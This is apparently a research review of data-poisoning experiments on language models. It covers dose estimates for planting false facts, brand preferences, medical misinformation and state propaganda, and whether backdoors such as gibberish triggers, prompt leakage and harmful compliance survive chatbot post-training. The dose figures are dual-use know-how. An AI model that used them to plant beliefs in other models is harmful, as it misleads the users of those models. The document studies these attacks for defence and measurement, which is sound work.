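The easiest outcome to produce is a changed likelihood, meaning the model gives the planted statement a higher probability relative to a rival statement. Suppose that when asked which of two cars is more comfortable, a model answers "Citroën" 2 percent of the time, "Renault" 3 percent, and something like "It depends" the other 95 percent. If poisoned text raises Citroën to 4 percent, a test that compares only the two names will record a reversal, but nearly every user will still get a reply such as "It depends".

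An answer counts as changed when the model writes the planted claim. To judge whether the model also holds the claim as a belief, Slocum and colleagues check whether it uses the claim in tasks that never mention it, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. "Belief" here mainly describes behaviour and does not imply that a model has convictions as people do.

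Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a wide gap between likelihoods and decisions in the same models. They further trained eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on short sentences about capital cities. For each target country, they added 1,000 sentences that named a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matched control models received the same number of true sentences.

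Each model then played a guessing game that had not appeared in its training. The board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A fixed program asked the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picked the city that best fit the answers. It could tolerate one wrong answer. If a model consistently answered as though Berlin were the capital, the program would pick Berlin every time.

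When Tian and Rizoiu directly compared the probabilities of the two capitals, the false one was more probable in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the game, the false training made models pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The training sentences probably explain part of this gap. For the smallest models, they came from just five templates and closely resembled the direct test, whereas the game tested the same fact in an unfamiliar way. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that varied documents mattered most when the test was indirect.

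A likelihood test can also miss damage, because a model may still give the true statement a higher probability after false text has changed its behavior. With 500 false sentences per country, the smallest model still gave the true capital a higher probability in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the model's pick switched from the true capital to the false one. In three model families, some written answers gave the false capital even though the true one had scored higher, while the reverse never happened.

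Some of the damage did not promote the false claim. Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters picked the right card in 88.1 percent of games after true training and 61.7 percent after false training, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Most of the additional errors were picks of unrelated cities. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can end up at a third city. Conflicting training text may thus make a model less reliable on a subject without instilling the planted claim.

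### Preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues ran the most informative dose experiment on pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 with small amounts of poison mixed in. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna, pairs taken from an earlier pretraining experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues.

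For each pair, the team planted 40 of its 60 handwritten questions and answers, which cited reasons such as comfort, cost or safety. The score was the percentage of the other 20 questions on which a model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen company. Clean base models scored between 52.1 and 55.3 percent.

The team set the dose as a share of training tokens: 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the dose in tokens is

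poison tokens = 40 × number of parameters × poison share

For the smallest model at the lowest share, this gives 40 × 65 million × 0.00001 = 26,000 tokens. The table lists the token counts for all 15 combinations and shows how much higher each base model scored than a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Poison share 0.001% | Poison share 0.01% | Poison share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
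| 65 million | 26,000 tokens: +3.0 points | 260,000 tokens: +9.5 | 2.6 million tokens: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000 tokens: +4.7 | 600,000 tokens: +16.0 | 6 million tokens: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 tokens: +6.5 | 1.04 million tokens: +15.1 | 10.4 million tokens: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000 tokens: +11.1 | 2.8 million tokens: +17.6 | 28.4 million tokens: +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens: +11.2 | 5.2 million tokens: +18.7 | 52 million tokens: +19.0 |

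The effect follows the number of poison tokens much more closely than their share of the training text. At a share of 0.001 percent, the shift nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. But models that trained on similar numbers of poison tokens shifted by similar amounts, even when the shares differed tenfold. The smallest model at 0.01 percent saw 260,000 poison tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, while the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent saw 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The largest model, also at 0.001 percent, saw 520,000 and shifted by 11.2 points.

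Up to about 3 million tokens of poison, each tenfold increase added roughly eight points to the shift. Beyond that, the effect levelled off near 20 points. At the highest share of poison, the shift looks almost independent of model size because even the smallest model had trained on 2.6 million tokens of poison and was close to the maximum. There is no sign of the sudden onset that Souly and colleagues saw between 100 and 250 documents. The lowest results are uncertain, though, because with only 20 test questions per pair of companies, a shift of three points could easily be chance.

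One result is an exception to this pattern. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 tokens at a share of 0.01 percent, clearly more than the largest model did with 520,000 tokens at a tenth of that share. Dilution may therefore matter somewhat. As in the main backdoor experiment, faster learning in the larger models could also hide an effect of dilution. To separate the effects of dilution and faster learning, researchers would have to train one model size on corpora of several lengths with a fixed amount of poison.

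### Forty examples, many times over

The poison repeated a small amount of text. Each question and answer pair was about 38 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so a set of 40 pairs contained about 2,000 tokens. At the lowest dose, a model trained on each pair about 13 times. This rose to about 260 times at 520,000 tokens and about 26,000 times at 52 million.

This repetition might explain why the effect levelled off. Once a model had learned the 40 examples thoroughly, further copies may have taught it little that carried over to new questions. Even after the heaviest poisoning, the models preferred the other company in more than a quarter of the test comparisons, which left room for a shift of more than 20 points. A campaign with more varied arguments might achieve that, or reach 20 points with fewer tokens.

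A real campaign would also struggle to get so many copies into a corpus, because deduplication would remove most of them. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing the poison into text that the Dolma 3 pipeline had already processed. To deliver hundreds of thousands of tokens, a campaign would probably have to reword its message many times, which propagandists can now do cheaply with a language model.

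Counting documents is misleading here too, because these passages are much shorter than the backdoor documents. The 250 backdoor documents contain 420,000 tokens, enough for about 8,400 passages, and the results suggest that that many would shift a base model's score by roughly ten points. But 250 passages would contain only about 12,500 tokens, less than half the lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested.

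### Wording and fine-tuning

The team wrote the poison in three formats: one that looked like a transcript of a user and an assistant, one with the labels "Q" and "A", and one with no labels. At a share of 0.1 percent, all three shifted the base models by 17.4 to 20.7 points. Removing everything that looked like a chatbot transcript would therefore not have prevented the effect.

The test made it easier for the poison to work, however, because the team questioned each base model in the same format as its poisoned text. Even the poisoned text without labels consisted of a question followed by a direct answer. A news article that praises one company in passing would give the model less practice at answering questions about that company, so the same number of tokens might have a smaller effect.

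After supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples, much less of the preference remained. These are the rises over clean fine-tuned models at the highest dose:

| Model size (parameters) | User and assistant | Q and A | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +7.4 points | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
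| 1.3 billion | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

In the largest model, a hundred times more poison made almost no difference after this stage. With the transcript format, the shift was 2.3 points at the lowest share of poison and 2.6 at the highest. Shifts this small could be due to chance. They are also changes in likelihood, and Graf and colleagues did not count how often a finished chatbot recommended Citroën.

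### When other text disagrees

The finding that the absolute number of poisoned tokens matters may apply only where competing text is weak. The largest model's corpus was 20 times the size of the smallest model's, and presumably contained about 20 times as many comparisons of Citroën and Renault. Those comparisons would have done little to counter the poisoned text if they were few, or if they favoured the two brands about equally often, as the clean models' scores suggest.

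The capital-city experiment shows what can happen when training text directly contradicts the false claim. In the runs with the two smallest models, Tian and Rizoiu kept 465 true sentences about each target country's capital. When they added 500 false ones, the false sentences made up

500 / (500 + 465) = 52 percent

of what the models read about that capital during this training. The false capital then had the higher probability in 18 of 33 cases, or 55 percent. With 1,000 false sentences, their share was 68 percent and the false capital came out ahead every time.

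The probabilities at the lower dose fit even better. Tian and Rizoiu define a model's preference for the false capital as

preference = p(false) / (p(true) + p(false))

where each p is an average probability per token. For the smallest model, the average differences they report correspond to a preference of about 46 percent in the cases where the true capital stayed ahead and 57 percent where it did not. Both are close to the false sentences' share of 52 percent. The model seems to have roughly matched the proportions in its recent training text, despite all the true statements it must have seen in pretraining.

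A test that records only which capital is ahead exaggerates such changes. If every preference for the false capital were 68 percent, the test would count it as the winner 100 percent of the time. This may explain why the direct results suggested a complete change while the decisions changed little, although the different form of the questions probably contributed too.

Churina and colleagues also found that false answers roughly followed the share of false statements, this time in text the models wrote. As a further test of belief, they asked models to justify their false answers. Early in the poisoned training, the models gave coherent explanations, such as that helium has four protons, which suggests that the change affected more than a single memorised phrase. The team also tested whether the false beliefs carried over to Russian after training in English. Correct answers became less common,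 but they were more often replaced by answers that matched neither version than by the planted one. A dose in one language may therefore have less effect in another, which matters for a campaign that spreads its articles over dozens of languages.

A useful working rule is that a fixed number of tokens may be enough to shift a model's belief when little other training text addresses the claim, but if other text directly contradicts the claim, the poisoned text must make up a substantial share of the text on that subject. Nobody has properly tested the boundary between the two cases.

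### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical falsehoods in the Pile, which includes research papers from the PubMed database. They used a language model to write 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent.

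That dose was a share of only 0.001 percent. The articles averaged 500 tokens, so the team used eight times as many documents as the backdoor experiment but little more than twice as many tokens. Unlike Graf and colleagues, Alber's team judged text that the models wrote, using a method that Tian and Rizoiu describe as a blinded clinical review of generated passages. The corpus also included so much medical research that it contained many accurate statements about vaccines, which contradicted the poison.

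This is the best evidence that a small share of ordinary-looking text in pretraining can change what a model writes about a well-covered subject. It should raise the probability of transfer, but two uncertainties limit how far. The usual wording leaves it unclear whether "4.8 percent" is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model wrote harmful text in 20 percent of its answers, for example, the poisoned model would do so in about 21 percent in the first case and 24.8 percent in the second. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, also describes the test prompts as adversarial, so the increase may not apply to the questions patients usually ask.

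Vaccines are also an unusual subject because the web already contains a lot of misinformation about them. The planted articles may have strengthened falsehoods that the model would have picked up anyway, which is presumably easier than introducing a new one. A campaign that repeats existing Kremlin narratives would also be strengthening falsehoods already on the web. A result at 100 billion tokens also does not show whether one million planted tokens would be enough in a corpus a hundred times larger, with a hundred times as much accurate text about vaccines.

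A good benchmark score is almost no evidence that a model is free of planted claims. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. Tian and Rizoiu tested their models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions from many subjects. A model with 9 billion parameters trained on a false capital scored only 0.3 points lower than one trained on the true capital, a difference small enough to be chance.

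Alber's team had some success with a filter that checked generated text against a structured database of medical knowledge. The filter caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages, and 81.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful. This method requires an agreed set of facts, which does not exist for recent events in a war.

### Thousands of documents for a firm belief

Slocum and colleagues used a much stricter test of success and needed many more documents to meet it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained as a chatbot, on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 invented documents about a single false claim. The documents averaged about 500 tokens. The claim typically began to show in the model's answers between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000, the model reliably endorsed the more plausible claims when asked about them directly. Larger doses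 continued to increase the effect for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

With the full 40,000 documents, many of the beliefs were hard to dislodge. The model endorsed the claims only slightly less when told that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. When a second model argued against each claim over four turns of conversation, the poisoned model usually kept to its position and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning also made little difference in a separate test with a 32-billion-parameter model. For most of the 24 claims, then, the model had learned more than a phrase to repeat when prompted.

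For plausible claims, the total amount of training mattered more than the number of different documents. When the team kept the number of training steps fixed, repeating a smaller collection several times weakened the effect only slightly. But for one implausible claim, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones cut the endorsement rate from 80 to 50 percent. Revising a set of poor documents to state the claim more directly and contradict each other less helped much more than making them look realistic.

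These doses do not carry over directly to web pretraining. Half of the fine-tuning text was about the planted claim and the rest was ordinary web text, a much higher concentration than the claim would have in a large corpus. The claim also came at the very end of training. Both differences should make it easier to plant. But the claim had to override what a large model had already learned, whereas a model early in pretraining has no settled answer. The range of 1 to 5 million tokens is best treated as a rough indication of how much text a firm belief can require.

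*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) measured whether Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, would accept any claim placed in a special section of its prompt, so the much lower dose it seems to suggest is not comparable. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model to do this with documents about 40 false claims, each document preceded by its claim, and then tested it on 80 claims it had never trained on.

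A trial counted as a success when the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. The untrained model did so 8 percent of the time. Training with one or ten documents per claim raised the rate to 21 percent, 100 documents to 28 percent, and 500 to 32 percent. (The paper's text gives the 8 percent figure for one document per claim, but its table shows that it belongs to the untrained model.) The test claims appeared only in the prompt, so these figures show how readily a model accepts what it has just read, which is closer to retrieval than to planting a claim through training.

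The study's results also depend on how belief is defined. If responses that named the prompt as their source also count, the untrained model followed the claim 30 percent of the time, and the model trained with 500 documents per claim followed it 57 percent of the time. To plant individual claims in the model itself, for comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained on 10,000 documents per claim, in line with the doses that Slocum and colleagues needed for a much larger model.

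### The doses side by side

As few as 250 documents of the length used in the backdoor experiment would probably (with a probability of about 0.7) shift a base model's likelihoods for a preference or event that little other text addresses. This estimate is based on the company experiment, which suggests a ten-point shift for that many tokens. The probability of a visible change in the base model's written answers is lower, about 0.2, because Alber's team found only a modest change with more than twice as many tokens, and Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least 2,000 documents. Both estimates assume that the documents all support the same claim and vary enough to survive deduplication.

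The table puts the main results in common units. Document and token counts are per planted claim or preference, except for the vaccine articles, which covered a whole subject. Both counts include repeated exposures. The document counts for Graf and colleagues assume 50 tokens per passage. The token counts for Churina and colleagues are upper limits based on the maximum length of their examples, and those for Tian and Rizoiu come from the runs with their two smallest models. The share is all planted text as a fraction of the data in the training stage where it was used.

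| Experiment | Training stage | Documents | Tokens | Share | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues, 65 million parameters | Pretraining | 520 | 26,000 | 0.001% | Likelihood | +3.0 points |
| Same model | Pretraining | 5,200 | 260,000 | 0.01% | Likelihood | +9.5 points |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Pretraining | 10,400 | 520,000 | 0.001% | Likelihood | +11.2 points; +2.3 after fine-tuning |
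| Same model | Pretraining | About 1 million | 52 million | 0.1% | Likelihood | +19.0 points; +2.6 after fine-tuning |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | 2,000 | 1 million | 0.001% | Harmful text written | +4.8 percent |
| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | About 70 | Up to 18,000 | 10% | Written answers | 5–9% false |
| Same experiment | Continued pretraining | About 350 | Up to 90,000 | 50% | Written answers | 27–33% false |
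| Same experiment | Continued pretraining | About 700 | Up to 180,000 | 100% | Written answers | More than 55% false |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Further training of finished models | 1,000 sentences, three times each | 24,000–60,000 | 35% | Likelihood | False capital ahead in 95.8–100% of cases |
| Same experiment | Further training of finished models | 1,000 sentences, three times each | 24,000–60,000 | 35% | Decisions in a game | +1.7 to +14.4 points |
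| Slocum and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a chatbot | 2,000–10,000 | 1–5 million | 50% | Written answers | Claim begins to appear consistently |

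## Experiments with real propaganda and rumours

Researchers wrote or generated nearly all the poison in those experiments, including the synthetic false facts that Churina and colleagues used. Two studies from 2026 come closer to a real campaign. One trained models on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted, and the other on Facebook posts that spread a rumour about bushfires in Australia.

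### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the media affects chatbots. Most concern China, whose Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to publish as news. The team started with 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

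They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl that has 189 million documents in Chinese. To compare two documents, they counted how often each sequence of five words occurred in each one, and calculated

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists of counts. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if their sequences occur in identical proportions. The team treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them, respectively, involved copying.

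About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the copied text. Counts by outlet, such as the one Li and colleagues made for FineWeb, miss the copies on other sites.

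Most of the 3.1 million matching documents share only some passages with the state's articles and are not complete pieces of propaganda. The paper also reports 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares copied text found anywhere with pages from a single site. When the team searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

To test whether commercial models had been trained on this material, the team took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the wording was in their training data, though it doesn't show that the material changed the opinions the models express.

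### Training a model on the scripts

The team experimented with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They continued pretraining three copies, each on a different Chinese corpus. The first corpus consisted of scripted news. The second held other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third was a sample of CulturaX, matched to the scripted articles only by length, from which the team had removed documents that resembled state-coordinated text.

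The team trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, then fine-tuned all the models on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. It asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the copy's answer about half the time.

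After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it did so almost 80 percent of the time. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and the one trained on CulturaX still described an autocratic state. The model trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country.

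This part of the research was an experiment, so it shows that the choice of training text caused the difference. The comparison of scripted with unscripted news is the most informative, because the articles covered similar subjects and all came from controlled newspapers. The shift after training on CulturaX suggests that ordinary Chinese web text also makes a model somewhat more favourable to the government, although that sample probably still contained some state-influenced text.

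The 80 percent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. A slightly warmer tone in eight out of ten answers would score the same as eight complete reversals. When GPT-4o rated each answer individually, scripted news still had the largest effect.

The dose was also large. The first 6,400 examples contained up to 6,400 × 512 = 3.3 million tokens, about eight times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. This stage of training used only scripted news, and the model had seen little earlier Chinese text that could offset it. Waight and colleagues note that a model probably retains recent examples better, and that they do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training. The effect shrank when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

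Scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in languages such as Russian and Spanish. A campaign to influence answers in many languages may therefore have to publish in most of them, as the Pravda network does.

### The same question in two languages

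Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without state media, so the team looked for indirect evidence of its influence. If Chinese state media has changed a model, its answers about China should be more favourable when the question is in Chinese than when it is in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as the more favourable one 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

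Four commercial models showed the same pattern, at rates from 68.8 to 88.2 percent, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. The pattern was stronger in each company's larger model. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The team chose the language of each question, so the effect of language on the answers is an experimental finding. The link to state media is an inference, because nobody varied these models' training data. Answers in Chinese could be more favourable because censors delete criticism, many people write patriotically, or developers do less post-training in Chinese. The questions about other countries make it unlikely that answers in Chinese are more favourable about every country, but they do not distinguish between these causes.

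The final study, which is correlational, covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. Models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems right for China, where they have both a large amount of copied text and an experiment showing the effect such text can have.

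The argument is harder to extend to the Pravda network. The team expects an institution to have the most influence if it produces a critical mass of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and belongs mainly to one country. A network that republishes the same stories clearly repeats its key phrases, but English is neither scarce in training data nor confined mainly to one country, and the network cannot censor the journalists who contradict it. The Chinese case therefore makes it more plausible that a very large volume of text can change a model, but it hardly raises the probability that 250 documents would.

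### A rumour about arson

During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences and charged 24 over fires that they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on passages from these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. (Their main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix, which gives the training details, identifies it as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.)

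In each run, 100 passages took up about 4,500 of 256,000 training tokens, or 1.76 percent. The rest of the text was the same in all three conditions. Tian and Rizoiu trained three models per condition, then gave each model 12 prompts, such as a request for a short news briefing. Ten of the prompts did not mention arson.

Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to prompts that did not mention arson. This is closer to what a propagandist wants than agreement with a leading question, because the rumour appeared in descriptions of the fires. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied between the three models trained on false posts. The claim appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers.

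Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people. Tian and Rizoiu therefore wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately, and asked four new questions of three models per condition:

| Wording of the passages | Number in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
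| Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the story from the wording, regardless of the number. An auditor who searched a chatbot's answers for "183" would miss many of the false ones. The models were also poor at remembering numbers, and those trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of charges in half their answers.

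Tian and Rizoiu also asked how many people police had charged, and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure exceeds neither. Between an early point in training and the end, the models trained on false posts almost stopped answering 183 (from 22 of 48 replies to 3), but their wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Tian and Rizoiu take this as a sign that the models forgot the number but kept the impression that it was large. But wrong results rose even more with neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts did not necessarily cause the increase. The final gap of 18 wrong results between the two groups is better evidence of the posts' effect.

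The rumour was easy to override. When the prompt explained the difference between arrests, charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. A chatbot that retrieves a reliable page when answering might also avoid repeating a rumour it learned in training.

### How large was the bushfire dose?

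The 100 passages contained about a hundredth as many tokens as the 250 backdoor documents. In a single run with 25 passages, 6 of the model's 12 answers still presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 12 in each control. Tian and Rizoiu do not treat this as evidence of how the effect changes with the number of passages, because one run is too few.

The dose was 1.76 percent of the training text, at least 17 times any share that Graf and colleagues tested in pretraining. In a corpus the size of SmolLM3's, 1.76 percent would be 197 billion tokens. At its 2024 rate, the Pravda network would need more than 30 years to publish that much, even if its articles were as long as the backdoor documents and all of them survived filtering.

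The model trained on the posts in a short run just before the test, without trillions of other tokens to dilute them, so the token count does not establish that a rumour is easier to plant than a backdoor.

### False answers and false decisions

In the guessing game about capital cities, from the same paper, models usually did not act on the false capital that they preferred in direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu found the same gap with other numbers of false sentences per country. For three of the models, the table shows how much more often they picked the false capital in the game than models trained on true sentences did:

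| Model | 128 false sentences | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +0.3 points | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | +6.0 | +10.3 | +17.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | +0.8 | +2.4 | +5.3 |

In the direct comparison, all nine results were between 98.3 and 100 percent. The direct test had reached its ceiling at the lowest dose, so it could not reveal that a larger dose did more damage. (The results for Llama and Gemma at 128 sentences each come from a single run.)

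Small models may show the gap because they are bad at the game. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, found the right capital in only 56.5 percent of games even after training on true sentences. But poor play cannot explain the result for Qwen3.5, which won 99.4 percent of games after training on true sentences and still won 96.1 percent after training on 1,000 false sentences per country. It had apparently retained the correct capitals and could use them, although it preferred the false capital in nearly every direct comparison.

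A question can also fail to reveal a false fact that the model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave the answer that matched the false capital in 1 of 231 cases when prompted for the answer alone, and in 63 when prompted to name the capital first. Only four of these questions met the paper's strict conditions for a fair test, such as showing that the model could give the false city's currency, but the pattern held in all four.

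An auditor who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true may therefore overstate or miss a campaign's effect. Asking for summaries, briefings and advice would better show what users see.

### Training on the truth again

Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models further on clean geography sentences that left out the affected countries, and false answers about capitals rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. When they trained on the true capitals instead, the models again preferred the right answer in nearly every direct comparison.

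In one version of this test, the false sentences had originally replaced the true ones. After correction, these poisoned models found the right capital in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing, whereas clean models given the same correction found it in 88.4 percent. The poisoned models' answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random. They no longer favoured the false capitals, which they picked in just 25 of 825 games.

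That result has limited relevance to a web campaign, which adds false text without deleting the true text. When the false sentences had appeared beside the true ones, the corrected models still won 82.7 percent of games. Both results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. In similar tests with Llama and Gemma, correction also damaged models that had never trained on false sentences, so poisoning could not be the only cause of the damage.

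### Untested campaigns

No study appears to have compared a model trained on Pravda articles with an otherwise identical model trained without them. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it audits existing models, testing four variants of Google's Gemma 3 on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The models' answers on the denial of atrocities stayed stable even when their answers on other topics drifted, which the paper attributes to the amount of evidence about atrocities in the training data. That explanation fits the argument about competing text, but outsiders cannot check it because Google has not published the training data.

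*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda, including the domains of the Pravda network, out of its training data. If someone trained the same model with the Pravda pages left in, comparing the two models would directly measure the network's effect.

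## What survives when the model is made into a chatbot

Such a comparison would also have to include post-training, because the public uses chatbots and rarely base models. The 250-document result and the largest shifts that Graf and colleagues measured both come from base models. How much of these effects reaches users depends on the last factor in the product, P(persistence | dose, inclusion, transfer).

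Post-training examples can contradict a planted behaviour directly, as when Souly and colleagues taught a model with a German backdoor to answer German questions in English. But most post-training data has nothing to do with any particular planted claim. In preference training, a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one A and a worse one B, and adjusts the model to reduce

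loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) / p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss falls as A becomes more probable relative to B. If no pair concerns the planted subject, the formula doesn't directly penalize the planted claim, and any change to it is a side effect.

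### Four kinds of poison

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining last through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma corpus. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, or 100 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, and trained them with DPO on the same data.

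The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. The finished models used a different format, so the planted behaviour had to carry over to it. The team planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
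| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or a false answer, over another | No | A consistent shift towards the planted choice |

The gibberish backdoor was also the only one the team tested at lower doses. A share of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the effect was still clear at 0.001 percent, or 1 million tokens. The next dose down, 100,000 tokens, was too small for a clear effect. The 250-document experiment used 420,000 tokens, which is between these two doses, so Zhang's results don't show whether its backdoor would have survived the same post-training.

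Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from a clean one. They did not measure how strong most of the behaviours had been in the base models, and gave only sample outputs. Their results therefore show that some of the poisoning's effect survived, but not what fraction.

This gap matters most for harmful requests. The team at first concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They later revised this explanation because the poisoned models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training. The trigger changed the models' output, but often into rambling text. The backdoor failed to carry over to the finished chatbot, but this is hardly any evidence that post-training removes backdoors.

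### About a million tokens per claim

The belief experiment is the closest of the four to an influence campaign. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They picked which product to favour at random, and always planted the wrong answer to the factual comparisons. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair. The team used 40 of them in the poison and 10 in the test.

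The score was the same kind of likelihood comparison that Graf and colleagues later used. After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows the size of the increases only in a chart, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. It reports no clear relationship between the effect and model size.

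The paper does not state how the team divided the poison among the 100 comparisons, but other details allow an estimate. The team planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. The gibberish experiment accounts for four settings, one per dose, which leaves one for each of the other behaviours. All 100 comparisons therefore probably shared a single budget of 100 million tokens. If the team divided it equally, each comparison received

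100 million / 100 = 1 million tokens

or 25,000 tokens for each of its 40 training questions and their answers. Since each exchange was only a sentence or two long, the model must have seen it hundreds of times.

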